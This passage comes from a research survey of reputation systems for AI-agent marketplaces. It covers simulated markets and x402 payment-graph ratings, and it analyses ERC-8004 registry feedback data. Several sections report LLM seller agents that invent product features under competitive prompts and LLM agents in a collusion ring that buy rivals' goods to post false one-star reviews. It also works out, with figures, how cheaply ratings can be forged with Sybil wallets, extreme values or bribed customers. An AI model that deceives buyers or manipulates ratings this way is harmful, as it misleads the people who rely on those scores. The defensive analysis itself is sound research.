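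Karten and colleagues also tested a more careful buyer, whose prompt listed the usual price range for each grade of car and warned that some sellers misrepresent quality. With six deceptive sellers and Gemini buyers, this cut the principal's share of revenue by about 30%. Buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even, with about as much trade as before. The advice depends on knowing what each grade normally costs. It would not help the pump firm, whose two translators charge the same price.

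Training helped only a little more. Karten and colleagues rewarded a small open model for spotting deceptive sellers and for buying well, which raised its detection rate from 88% to 92%. It still bought from deceptive sellers 11% of the time. The models in Agent Bazaar are much newer than GPT-4o, but Karten and colleagues ran each setting only three times. They also ran the market with hidden ratings but published results only for visible ratings, so we can't tell how much the ratings helped.

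### Telling sellers to be honest

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested language models as sellers, using product listings based on the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. They gave each seller a list of the product's true features and told it to include only those. Under competitive pressure, four models still fabricated features at rates of 63% to 80%. The invented features included claims that a buyer can't check before paying, such as "organic" or "fully waterproof".

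The pressure, however, was itself an instruction. One version told sellers that their "ONLY objective" was to beat competitors on attractiveness. Another told them to match every feature that a top rival listed, and to "Ignore generic disclaimers." The sellers therefore had two conflicting orders, and the result mainly shows that they often followed the order to win. It doesn't show that competition alone makes an honest agent lie, but it is still useful because a real owner may well ask for both honesty and sales in the same prompt.

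Yang and colleagues tried six wordings of the honesty instruction, including a polite request, an ethical appeal and a checklist. Only a warning that false claims would bring complaints and a lower reputation made much difference. Under pressure to win at all costs, it reduced fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1 mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the other two models stayed at 72% and 81%.

Yang and colleagues showed language-model buyers two listings for the same product, one honest and one with false features added. Even the most sceptical model chose the dishonest listing 80% of the time when it had one false feature, and more often when it had several. The buyers had no way to check the features, so they weren't being careless, but their choices gave the sellers a good reason to lie.

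### A penalty that rises with reputation

Yang and colleagues therefore designed a penalty, called CARP, for a platform that can't check claims and sees only complaints. Some misled buyers never complain, and about 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake. A seller's reputation, *r*, runs from 0 to 1, and the seller sees it as a number of stars. It recovers a little each round and falls by

P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

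- **D** is the share of buyers who complain.
- **τ** is the complaint rate that the platform forgives. It is about 7.5%, which leaves a margin above the 5% of mistaken complaints.
- **c** sets the overall strength of the penalty.
- **λ** sets how much harsher the penalty is for sellers with a high reputation. It is about 3.6.

CARP does not penalize honest sellers, because only about 5% of their buyers complain. In the simulations, these sellers kept all of their sales under CARP, compared with 96% under the Beta score of Jøsang and Ismail and 91% under a flat penalty strong enough to deter cheats.

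Yang and colleagues justify punishing a trusted seller more than a less trusted one with the same complaint rate by assuming that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so fewer of those it misleads realise it and complain. Each complaint then represents more deceived buyers. This assumption is plausible, but they didn't measure it, and they note that a platform couldn't estimate it from complaints alone.

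With λ at 3.6, buyers misled by a seller with no stars are 4.6 times as likely to complain as buyers misled by one with five. Say the rates are 92% and 20%, and each seller misleads half of its buyers:

| | No stars | Five stars |
|---|---|---|
| Misled buyers who complain | 92% | 20% |
| Overall complaint rate, D | 48.5% | 12.5% |
| Complaints above the forgiven 7.5% | 41% | 5% |
| Multiplier, 1 + λr | 1 | 4.6 |
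| Penalty | 0.41c | 0.23c |

Under a flat penalty, the five-star seller's penalty would be only 0.05c, about an eighth of the other seller's. The multiplier raises that fraction to more than half. A gap remains because forgiving the first 7.5% of complaints helps the seller whose victims complain least. On these figures, a five-star seller could mislead about 17% of its buyers without any penalty, compared with about 3% for a seller with no stars.

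The penalty protected buyers mainly because sellers who lied lost their reputation and sold less. On its own, it hardly changed how much the sellers lied. Fabrication fell sharply only when Yang and colleagues also sent each seller a note after its reputation dropped. The note said the latest change to the listing was hurting the seller and told the seller to reverse it. A version that kept reminding the seller in later rounds reduced fabrication by about 60 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the others. A neutral note of the same length, sent at the same times, had no effect.

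Yang and colleagues call this self-interested honesty, since the note contains no mention of honesty and sellers who faced no penalty went on lying. But the note does contain instructions, so the sellers may partly have been following those. The penalty didn't work on its own, which is a problem for models that assume calculating sellers, such as the one by Gatta and colleagues. The sellers in this experiment could see their reputation and sales, but most of them didn't connect a fall with their own false claims until somebody pointed it out.

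Yang and colleagues leave colluding sellers to future work, but such sellers could exploit CARP with fake complaints about honest rivals. An honest seller with the usual 5% of mistaken complaints exceeds the limit if fake ones add 2.5 percentage points. After that, each further complaint does 4.6 times as much damage to a five-star seller as to one with no stars, so the most trusted honest sellers would be the best targets.

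### Buyers who rate falsely by arrangement

In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), a different team from RepuNet's, simulated a collusion ring that posted false ratings. Their standard set-up had 900 ordinary agents and 100 malicious ones. In the shopping version, malicious buyers helped malicious sellers by giving bad products high scores and good products low ones. All the agents ran on small language models, mainly a 2024 model with seven billion parameters. The team ran each experiment ten times.

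Buyers could review only what they had bought, which is a stricter rule than ERC-8004 enforces. The ring got around it by buying the products it wanted to review. In one example, a malicious buyer noted the high rating and good reviews of an honest seller's baby toy set and bought two. It then gave them one star out of five and wrote that they were unsafe and of very poor quality. A market that required proof of payment would have accepted the review, because the purchase was real. Unlike an owner who pays its own agent, this buyer didn't get its money back, so attacking a rival this way costs the price of the goods.

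The researchers compared a ring whose leader assigned tasks with one whose members watched and copied each other. The ring without a leader sold more and made more profit. Both rings used false ratings, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the profit came from those ratings.

Halfway through some runs, the platform attached a warning to every product from a malicious seller, and the ring's profits stopped growing. This was a best case, because the simulated platform had perfect information about which sellers were malicious. A more realistic defence used GPT-4 to review each agent's recent behaviour and ban those that looked malicious. Its accuracy fell from 94.7% in the second round of checks to 91.3% in the tenth. A detector that cleared every agent would have scored 90%, because 90% of the agents were honest. In the tests on misinformation, malicious agents that saw others banned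 became subtler, and the detector caught fewer of them.

The malicious buyers lied because they were prompted to, and the record of the toy purchase came with a reminder to leave a low rating and a bad comment. The experiment therefore shows that even a small and dated model can carry out a rating scheme and write a convincing false review. It can't show how often agents with different owners would start trading praise without being told to.

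The other simulated markets don't test whether agents make deals over ratings either. Lei and colleagues told their buyers to rate honestly, the sellers in Agent Bazaar couldn't vote, and Yang and colleagues calculated complaints from a formula. A direct test would reward agents with separate principals for higher ratings, let them rate and message each other, and count how many made a deal.

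## Attacks simulated on real payment records

The agents in those experiments spent imaginary money. Software now also makes real payments through x402, a protocol for paying over web requests, and these have left millions of public records. Because a customer might pay $8 for a translation but only a fraction of a cent to post a perfect rating, a buyer might learn more from the payments a translator has received than from its reviews.

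Shi and Joo (2025), in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, proposed treating each payment as an endorsement, weighted by the payer's own reputation. If ten thousand new wallets each pay $1 to a spam service, they add nothing to its score, because none of them has a reputation. Shi and Joo didn't test what an attack would cost. Because a service's score depends on the weighted average reputation of its payers, an attacker can use wallets with no reputation to lower an honest rival's score. Suppose 50 reputable customers have each paid a good service $100. The formula weights a payment by the logarithm of one plus its value, so these payments have a total weight of 231. An attacker can add another 231 by sending 23,200 payments of one cent from wallets with no reputation. This halves the reputation that the service gets from its customers and costs the attacker $232.

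*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of attacks using 66.1 million x402 payments worth $6.1 million. The payments were made between 23 March and 26 August 2026 and link 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers on 16 blockchains. The median payment was one cent. The researchers work for Circle, which issues USDC, the dollar-backed token used in most x402 payments, so their employer gains if agents come to rely on these payments.

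Ramji and colleagues justify using payments partly by saying that agents rarely leave ratings, and cite Xiong and colleagues for a total of fewer than 4,000. That figure is wrong. Xiong and colleagues counted 155,300 feedback records on three networks by mid-May. The reviewers on those networks add up to 3,767, so Ramji and colleagues may have mistaken reviewers for ratings. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 527,270 records on 26 networks by 3 August. Since ratings are not scarce, the case for using payments has to rest on their being harder to fake.

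### From known providers to new ones

Anduin starts from the providers that a buyer has already paid. It finds those providers' other customers and ranks the other providers that these customers pay. Each buyer gets a separate ranking.

Suppose the pump firm has paid $4 to an online technical dictionary. A lawnmower maker has paid $8 to the same dictionary and $8 to a translation agent, T. A toy shop has paid $1 to each. The firm has never used T, and Ramji and colleagues offer three rules for rating it:

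- **Maximum flow** gives T a rating of 4. The firm's $4 limits what can pass through the dictionary, however many customers share it.
- **The summation rule** gives each customer its own copy of the firm's $4. The lawnmower maker can pass on $4 and the toy shop $1, so T gets 5.
- **The amplified rule** counts the dictionary's customers who have also paid T, which is two, and doubles the firm's limit to $8. The customers share this larger limit, and the lawnmower maker can pass on all of it, so T gets 8.

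### Why extra wallets do not help

T's owner could open a thousand wallets and have each pay T. Ramji and colleagues prove that under any of the three rules, T's rating still can't exceed what its owner pays to honest providers. They assume that the attacker owns none of the providers the buyer already uses, and that no honest customer has ever paid the attacker's service. The proof then takes four steps:

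1. Every route to T runs from the buyer to a known provider, then to another customer of that provider, and then to T.
2. No honest customer has paid T, so the customer on the route must be one of the attacker's own wallets.
3. That wallet is on the route only because it paid the known provider. The attacker doesn't own the provider and can't get the money back.
4. A wallet can pass on no more than it paid the known providers. T's rating is therefore at most the total that all the attacker's wallets paid them.

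An attacker with $100 can send it all through one wallet or send $1 through each of 100 wallets, and the rating is at most 100 either way. The amplified rule raises only the limit between the buyer and its provider, so the fourth step still holds.

The theorem limits the attacker's score, but reaching first place may still take few resources if the honest candidates also have low scores. Measuring how much it takes requires real data.

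### Accuracy and the price of first place

Ramji and colleagues used the 90 days of payments up to 21 June to predict what buyers did in the next 30 days. They could test the predictions on 813 buyers who went on to pay an established provider they had never paid before. Each buyer had 381 candidate providers on average, so a random guess would be right about 0.25% of the time. The researchers then inserted a fake provider into the records and calculated the minimum an attacker would have to spend to raise it in all 813 buyers' rankings.

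| Rule | Buyers whose next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments received from anyone | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Spending by shared customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summation | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

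Maximum flow predicts badly because it caps every rating at the buyer's own past spending. Many candidates reach that cap, so 78% of buyers had ties between candidates. The amplified rule is about as accurate as counting shared customers, but reaching first place under it costs 23 times as much. The $8,259 is a fifth of what the 813 buyers spent in the 90 days.

The paper's headline accuracy for the amplified rule is 23.6%, slightly better than counting shared customers. With 813 buyers, the difference amounts to about three buyers' purchases. The 23.6% comes from a version that uses the logarithm of each customer's spending, whereas the $8,259 figure comes from one that uses dollars plus network fees. Using logarithms would probably make the attack cheaper. One customer who has paid a known provider $100 counts for 4.6, but a hundred wallets that have each paid it $1 count for 69 in total,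 provided the buyer has also paid that provider at least $1.

Including fees causes a different problem. Each payment counts as its value plus 1.7 cents, which assumes that the payer also pays the fee. But *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that the *facilitator*, the company that submits an x402 payment to the blockchain, often pays it instead. An attacker who buys something for a tenth of a cent would then get 1.8 cents of rating, eighteen times what it spent, and the guarantee would fail. Ramji and colleagues report that the exact size of the fee hardly matters, but their attacker always pays it. Counting only the value of each payment would avoid the problem and still put the right provider first for 22.5% of buyers.

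Ranking by payments received would also lose its apparent safety if attackers paid no fees, because the $217,539 cost of attacking it consists of 12.8 million fees. Ling and colleagues found three wallets that had paid themselves 27 million times in about two weeks, at almost no cost to their owner.

An attacker can target a few large buyers instead of all 813. The largest spent $12,612 in the 90 days, and ranking first with that buyer alone costs $291 under the amplified rule, or 2.3% of its spending. Under the simpler rule, which counts shared customers, it costs $1.86. Targeting the 79 biggest spenders, who account for 91% of the money, costs $5,490 under the amplified rule and $53 under the simpler one. The cost may be so low relative to the largest buyer's spending because a rival's score depends on what other customers spend, which needn't rise with the buyer's own budget. A marketplace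 that advertised the 20% figure would lead its largest buyer to think it was safer than it is.

### How much payment history to use

Ramji and colleagues repeated the accuracy test on the same buyers with shorter histories, using the amplified rule and fee-inclusive dollars:

| Days of history | Average number of candidates | Next provider among the candidates | Next provider ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
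| 15 | 261 | 70.5% | 12.9% |
| 30 | 304 | 83.4% | 24.7% |
| 45 | 337 | 87.2% | 21.2% |
| 60 | 356 | 88.4% | 21.5% |
| 75 | 368 | 89.7% | 23.0% |
| 90 | 381 | 90.7% | 22.8% |

Fifteen days of history is clearly too little. Accuracy peaks at 30 days, which Ramji and colleagues explain by noting that more history makes the candidate list longer. They may be right, but accuracy rises again at 75 days even though the list keeps growing. With 813 buyers, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the peak could be partly due to chance.

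These results show how much history helps predict the next purchase, but not how quickly a rating falls when a provider gets worse. Every payment within the window counts in full, so a 90-day score falls slowly. But the window also forces an attacker to renew its fake record, because fake payments expire too. Ramji and colleagues calculated the cost of attacks only for the 90-day window.

The paper's most accurate version ignores amounts and counts the days on which a buyer paid a provider, so a burst of purchases in one afternoon counts once. It ranked the right provider first for 25.5% of buyers. The main attack tests leave it out because a forger would need time as well as money, and waiting time has no obvious dollar price. But an attacker would hardly have to wait, because a thousand wallets can each buy something from a known provider on the same day, and the summation and amplified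 rules add them all up.

### Attackers with real customers

The proof covers only a provider whose whole record is fabricated. A translation agent that served honest customers well for a year and then became careless falls outside it, because those customers' payments are real. Its owner didn't have to spend anything to build the reputation and earned money doing so. Gatta and colleagues' calculations about exploiting a good reputation apply here, and Anduin adds no deterrent of its own.

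The assumption that an attacker owns none of the buyer's known providers can also easily fail. Suppose the pump firm once paid $5 to a weather service whose owner also runs T. The owner opens a thousand wallets, and each pays $5 to the weather service and $5 to T. The owner gets this money back, so the same $10 can fund each wallet in turn. Under the summation and amplified rules, T's rating reaches 5,000 for about $50 in fees, while maximum flow would limit it to 5. The two looser rules predict purchases much better, but an attacker who has made a single small sale to the buyer can get around their protection.

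T's owner can also bribe real customers. The lawnmower maker has already paid the dictionary $8 for its own reasons. If it pays T another $8 and T's owner secretly returns the money with a small bribe, T gets the same rating as it would from a genuine sale. The theorem still formally holds, because the lawnmower maker is now one of the attackers and its old payments to the dictionary count as their spending, but those payments cost the attackers nothing extra. As with mutual praise between real parties, nothing in the payment network distinguishes this from honest business.

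### What a payment is evidence of

A payment shows that someone used a service, or tried to. *A402* (2026), a proposal for tying payment to delivery, points out that x402 confirms the payment before the customer gets the result, so a provider can take the money and send nothing. In Anduin, the cheated customer's payment raises the provider's rating as much as a satisfied customer's would. Even if the customer never returns, the payment counts until it leaves the window. Repeat purchases are better evidence, but 51% of the buyer-provider pairs had only one payment.

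Many payments also have no independent customer behind them. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, tracing where each wallet's money came from and where it went. Wallets paying themselves, or passing money round closed loops, made 21% of the payments. Another 64% stayed within groups of linked wallets, which most often shared a source of funds. In one group, 337 wallets sent 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98% of the money to the wallets' original funder. A common funder doesn't prove fraud, because a company that manages wallets for its customers may fill them from one account. But payments inside such a group aren't evidence that independent buyers chose the seller.

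Ramji and colleagues removed only self-payments, so some of their buyers may be wallets that one owner moves to a new provider together. Their period overlaps with the last three months of Ling and colleagues' data, though the largest burst of self-payments was over by then. In one linked group, 70% of the payers made their first payment on the same day. Such coordinated moves are easy to predict from shared customers, so the accuracy figures may overstate how well the ratings would serve a buyer acting alone. One buyer paying one seller can also produce a large payment count. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), an analysis by a data vendor, found one wallet that had paid the same seller 13.2 million times in 52 days.

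Anduin gives no ratings to a buyer with no past payments, and it can't rate a new provider until a shared customer pays it. Ramji and colleagues suggest starting new buyers on a vetted list. Most buyers in their data would hardly have used the ratings, since only 3,656 of the 136,646 in the 90-day sample paid anyone in the next 30 days. The 813 test buyers came from those 3,656. According to Bitquery, fewer than 5% of the Base sellers that took one to nine payments in July took any in August, compared with 97% of those that took a thousand or more. Payment history is therefore most useful for choosing among sellers that are already busy.

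*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) ties payments to buyers' verdicts. Agents extend limited amounts of trust to one another, much as in Resnick and Sami's trust accounts. A payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the provider, and the system sets that amount aside until the buyer reports back. A good or neutral report frees the trust for later payments, and a bad one uses it up permanently. If honest agents have extended $20 of trust to a provider and its fake identities, those agents can have at most $20 at risk with the group at any time, even if the provider used to be honest.

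This lets malicious buyers file false complaints and use up trust between honest agents, but they must first pay honest providers. If a chain of trust can have at most four links, each dollar they pay can destroy at most $3 of that trust. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, honest buyers' exposure stayed within the limit. AgentValve still needs some trusted participants at the start, as EigenTrust does. Approving a typical payment also costs between 4 and 21 cents on Ethereum. The pump firm could easily afford that fee when buying a manual, but it is several times the price of a typical x402 purchase.

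## What the records in live agent registries contain

ERC-8004 registries accept ratings without any check like AgentValve's. Xiong and colleagues collected everything that people and programs had posted on three networks by 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
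| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents have a valid file that names a service, and the service may not work. ASPERN, a company that sells data on agents, tried to reach 2,088 agent servers on 30 November, according to its page of live figures, *Rating changes*. Only 613 replied, 279 of them without an error.

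An empty registration isn't necessarily suspicious, because an owner may reserve an identity before building the agent, and some platforms register identities in bulk for their users. An account linked to one platform, Nookplot, registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to other wallets. Just 446 bulk transactions created nearly half of the agents on Ethereum. More than 49,000 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain, share the description "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation".

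Many empty registrations also have ratings, which is harder to explain. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a registration file at the end of the study. The pump firm could find such an agent's score in the registry, but not what the agent does or how to contact it. Only 4,495 of the rated agents had both a valid file and a declared service.

Xiong and colleagues then tested whether buyers could use the plain average of an agent's ratings to decide whom to trust. They set four conditions: the ratings must measure the same thing, a few dishonest raters must not be able to move the average at will, each rating must come from a real transaction, and manipulating the average must cost more than it can earn.

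### Numbers on different scales

The standard fixes no scale for the tags on a feedback record, so reviewers have chosen their own:

| Tag | Network | Records | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| miner-vouch | Base | 957 | Always 1 |
| trade | Base | 2,946 | Always 0 |
| personality | BNB Smart Chain | 5,309 | 65 to 95 |
| risk-assessment | Base | 103 | 4.58 to 7.6 |
| review | Ethereum | 19 | 3 to 100, with a median of 4 |
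| revenues | Base | 732 | 50 to 4,971 |
| identity | Base | 11 | −10 to 20 |

The 1 in "miner-vouch" presumably means yes. If an agent has one quality rating of 90 and nine of these vouches, its plain average is

(90 + 9 × 1) / 10 = 9.9,

so nine endorsements have turned a good score into a terrible one. The vouches aren't much use on their own either. All 957 are the same, so they can't help a buyer choose between two agents that both have one.

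Averaging each tag separately solves only part of the problem. Some people who used the "review" tag on Ethereum seem to have rated out of five stars, and others out of 100. A site that discards values outside 0 to 100 would remove most of the revenue figures, but it would still keep a 4, which could mean four stars out of five or 4%.

Many records don't concern the quality of an agent's work. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) contains 980 records from 197 addresses, and its common tags include "liveness" and "reachability" as well as "quality" and "helpfulness". The pump firm could learn from a perfect liveness score that a translation agent answers messages, but not whether it can translate.

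### How one record moves an average

An earlier draft of the Ethereum standard accepted only scores from 0 to 100. The deployed contract accepts any number from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸, so that developers can also record measurements such as revenue and response times. A single record can therefore move a simple average to any realistic value.

Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*. Their total is *nm*, and one more record with the value *v* changes the average to

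(nm + v) / (n + 1).

To move the average to a target *t*, an attacker sets this expression equal to *t* and solves for *v*:

v = (n + 1)t − nm.

A single record of −1,056 would lower the average of Agent B, the translation agent with 12 ratings averaging 88, to 0. A record of 231 would instead raise it to 99. With more honest ratings, an attacker only has to enter a larger number. The most-rated agent that Xiong and colleagues found had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one record of about −155,045 would lower its average to 0.

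If a reader ignores values outside 0 to 100, the attacker needs several records. Adding *k* zeros gives an average of nm / (n + k), which is below *t* when

k > n(m − t) / t.

Adding *k* perfect scores gives (nm + 100k) / (n + k), which reaches *t* when

k ≥ n(t − m) / (100 − t).

Suppose the pump firm hires only agents with an average of at least 80. B's average is eight points above that, and a rival could disqualify it with two zeros. If B's 12 ratings instead averaged 72, eight points below the threshold, its owner would need five perfect scores to qualify it. With any threshold above 50, a fake zero moves the average further than a fake 100, so pushing an agent below the threshold takes fewer fakes than lifting one from the same distance below it.

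The cap would help the most-rated agent more. An attacker would need 387 ratings of zero to bring its score below 80, but these would cost only about a dollar at Base prices. Few agents have nearly that many ratings. The average per rated agent is 2.0 on Ethereum, 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain and 4.3 on Base.

### The money at stake

Xiong and colleagues take the fee for posting one record as the cost of an attack, because one record is enough to move the uncapped average. The median fee is $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. They compare the Base fee with the payments that agents on Base had received through x402. Among agents whose payments they could trace, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times the fee.

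This comparison is imperfect because $0.70 is the median agent's total earnings, and a fake rating might bring in only a small part of that or nothing. Still, it shows that a forger needs very little extra business to break even. The low median also suggests that there wasn't much to steal from a typical agent's customers, although the true amounts may be higher because Xiong and colleagues left out payments to wallets shared by several agents and payments held by a middleman. They couldn't tell which agent had earned those payments.

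They didn't measure whether ratings affected which agents customers paid, or whether any buyer lost money by trusting a manipulated score.

### Ratings without evidence of a job

Across the three networks, only 853 of the 155,300 feedback records include the optional proof of payment or identify a task. On each network, at least 98.7% of the records have neither.

Some of those reviewers may have used the agent without attaching a receipt. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever made an x402-style payment to anyone. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. The test counts even payments to a different agent, but it misses customers who used a free service, paid in another currency, or paid from one wallet and posted the review from another. A stranger has little reason to rely on the other 94.9% of the feedback, though not all of it is invented.

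Even when a reviewer supplies a receipt, the contract doesn't check it. On Base, 669 records include a code that should identify an x402 payment. Xiong and colleagues traced the codes to real payments, and 668 of the payments went to a single escrow account, where a marketplace called the Agent Commerce Protocol holds customers' money until a job is finished. The payment into escrow doesn't show which agent got the money. The marketplace also pays agents at addresses that don't match the wallets they declare in ERC-8004, so the contract couldn't confirm even a genuine receipt by looking for a payment to the declared wallet.

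### Grouping reviewers by who funded them

A new wallet needs a little of the network's own currency before it can post anything. Someone who opens fifty wallets to praise one agent will often fund them all from the same account, and those transfers are public.

Xiong and colleagues looked up who had first sent money to each reviewer's wallet. They treated reviewers with the same first funder as a suspected group, and traced chains of funding, so that if A funded B and B funded C, then B and C belonged together. The same address can exist on all three networks, so they also linked reviewers whom one account had funded on different networks. They then removed every rating from the reviewers they had flagged in this way:

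| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from those reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median change for affected agents that kept some ratings | −11.0 points | +9.1 points | +0.2 points |

If the flags are right, nearly nine in ten rated agents on Base have no independent rating. But, as with x402 payments, a common funder doesn't prove a common owner. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from the same wallet. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders but describe no step for removing exchange wallets, which are usually ordinary accounts. Two strangers who used the same exchange could therefore end up in one suspected group.

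The records with receipts suggest that this is a real problem. On Base, Xiong and colleagues flagged 713 of the 770 records that declared a payment (92.6%), the same rate as among records with no evidence. They conclude that a declared payment doesn't indicate whether a review is genuine, because a reviewer can put anything in the field. Yet they had traced 669 of the 770 records to real payments, so at least 612 of the flagged records have real payments behind them. The reviewers may have been a ring paying itself through the marketplace, people who copied codes from other people's payments, or ordinary customers whose wallets the marketplace had funded, and the flag can't distinguish these cases.

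The evidence is much stronger when wallets with one funder also behave alike. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets never did anything again. Exactly eight earlier transactions appeared in the histories of 56 wallets. Independent customers are unlikely to have behaved this way. The headline figures leave out this group because they exclude wallets funded by smart contracts, so the method can miss fake reviewers as well as flag honest ones. An attacker could also evade the method by funding each wallet from a different exchange.

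On Ethereum, nine wallets funded by the same source wrote 90 ratings of three agents, apparently to promote them, and 89% of the scores were 100. The 20 reviewers in the largest group on BNB Smart Chain wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all the feedback on the network, including 6,295 in their busiest 24 hours. They mostly gave a score of 70, often for "personality". They clearly weren't 20 independent customers, but it's hard to see why anyone would pay for thousands of middling scores. They may have been running an automated test or trying to make the registry look busy.

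### Whether the flagged ratings inflated scores

On Ethereum, the flagged ratings did seem to inflate scores. Inflation was greatest among agents with valid files and declared services, which a buyer would be most likely to hire. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of these agents. Among those that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ratings lowered the median score by 15.9 points.

On the other two networks, the median score rose after the removal, which would be surprising if the reviewers were selling praise. Some may have been attacking rivals, but the mixed scales are enough to explain a rise. Removing a flagged reviewer's vouch of 1 or trade value of 0 raises the average, whatever the reviewer meant by it.

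The size of these changes is uncertain too. Another table in the same study gives similar figures to those above for the share of agents left with no ratings (15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%), but gives the median rise on Base as 9.0 points instead of 0.2, and the fall on Ethereum as 7.0 instead of 11.0.

Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between an agent's score on one network and its score on another. This fits their view that the scores measure little, since scores that reflected quality should agree across networks. However, owners' claims to run the same agent on two networks are unverified, and mixed scales could hide a real correlation.

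The Ethereum records may still contain some information. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a study OB-David posted to an Ethereum research forum, found that up to 9 June, adjusted reputations tended to be better for more active agents. OB-David cautions that the relationship isn't strictly causal. An owner who wants an agent to look successful can pay for both activity and ratings.

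### The designers' answer and the proposed repairs

ERC-8004 is not designed for buyers to use a plain average of all reviews. The specification warns that such an average is open to Sybil attacks, and the deployed summary function works only if the caller lists the reviewers to include. The earlier Ethereum draft anticipates that others will build systems to rate the reviewers.

This is a good answer for a buyer that already knows some reviewers, but a new buyer doesn't know whom to list. Xiong and colleagues also object that the expected system for rating reviewers doesn't yet exist. Some services calculate their own scores. Helixa, for example, ignores the plain average and scores agents on Base from 0 to 100. Xiong and colleagues argue that any such service still depends on unreliable records, but they didn't test how well its scores resist manipulation.

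They showed their findings to the Ethereum team and recommend seven changes:

- Define one test for whether a registered agent is live, and hide inactive agents from search tools.
- Give every tag a unit, a permitted range and a direction, and define one standard tag for an overall rating.
- Replace the plain average with a median or an average that drops extreme values. Limit how much one reviewer can count, and give more weight to scores that many reviewers with evidence support.
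- Require each rating to refer to a payment or task that the contract can verify. If that is too strict at first, report ratings with and without evidence separately.
- Make it more expensive to influence a score when more money depends on it, for example by taking a deposit from reviewers who lose a dispute.
- Supply a standard defence against Sybil identities, including limits on the combined influence of wallets with one funder.
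- Make each network's records reliable before letting scores move between networks.

The first two would remove a lot of confusion without requiring anyone to identify a cheat. Using a median would keep a single extreme value from distorting an agent's score, and limiting the number of ratings per reviewer would deal with cases like the reviewer on Base who rated the same agent 1,181 times. But neither would stop someone with many wallets. Agent B has 12 ratings, so someone could control its median with 13 fake ones, which would cost about 3.5 cents on Base.

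Requiring a payment would add little to the cost of the attack, since an owner can pay its own agent. Limiting each funder's influence would make the attack harder, but if the limit applied to exchanges, thousands of honest customers would share one person's influence. The two measures would work better together, because an attacker would need separate sources of funds as well as real payments. Deposits would also raise the cost, provided someone could judge disputes fairly.

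### Newer counts

Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 registered agents on 26 networks on 3 August 2026, but their figures can't be compared directly with those from May. They report 11,705 feedback records on BNB Smart Chain, fewer than half the 29,444 that Xiong and colleagues found there. Revoked feedback stays on the blockchain, so the total can't have fallen, and the two teams must have counted differently. Xiong and colleagues read the records directly from the blockchains, while Jin and colleagues took totals from a public registry service. Both teams found that about 79% of all feedback was on Base, so that figure at least seems reliable.

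Most ratings still come from very few sources. The next table compares the latest figures from ASPERN with an October copy of ASPERN's *Independent evidence and risk intelligence for autonomous capital*:

| | October 2026 | After 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 941,317 | 2,358,039 |
| Ratings | 735,701 | 911,582 |
| Rated agents | 93,000 | 236,802 |
| Rated agents with exactly one rater | 81% | 92% |
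| Ratings written by ten addresses | 42% | 34% |

The share of ratings from the ten most active addresses fell from 42% to 34% because those addresses nearly stopped writing while others continued. Both percentages work out at about 309,000 ratings. The others added about 176,000 ratings, and the number of rated agents grew by about 144,000, so most of the growth gave more agents a first rating rather than a wider spread of opinion. Even without any guess about who funded whom, a buyer looking at one of the 217,859 agents with a single rater is reading one opinion, which could easily be the owner's.

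Independent checks of agents' work have not grown in the same way. In April, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed the Validation Registry as running only on test networks while the registry's developers finished the design for attestation. When 0G Labs (2026) announced in July that ERC-8004 was on its blockchain, it named only the identity and reputation registries. In February, Nillion (2026) had announced a live validation service for ERC-8004 agents, but it runs on Nillion's own network and isn't the shared registry that the standard describes.

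### Votes on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, similar to Reddit, where agents post, comment, and vote each other's posts up or down. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 44,411 posts from Moltbook's first five days, up to the end of January 2026.

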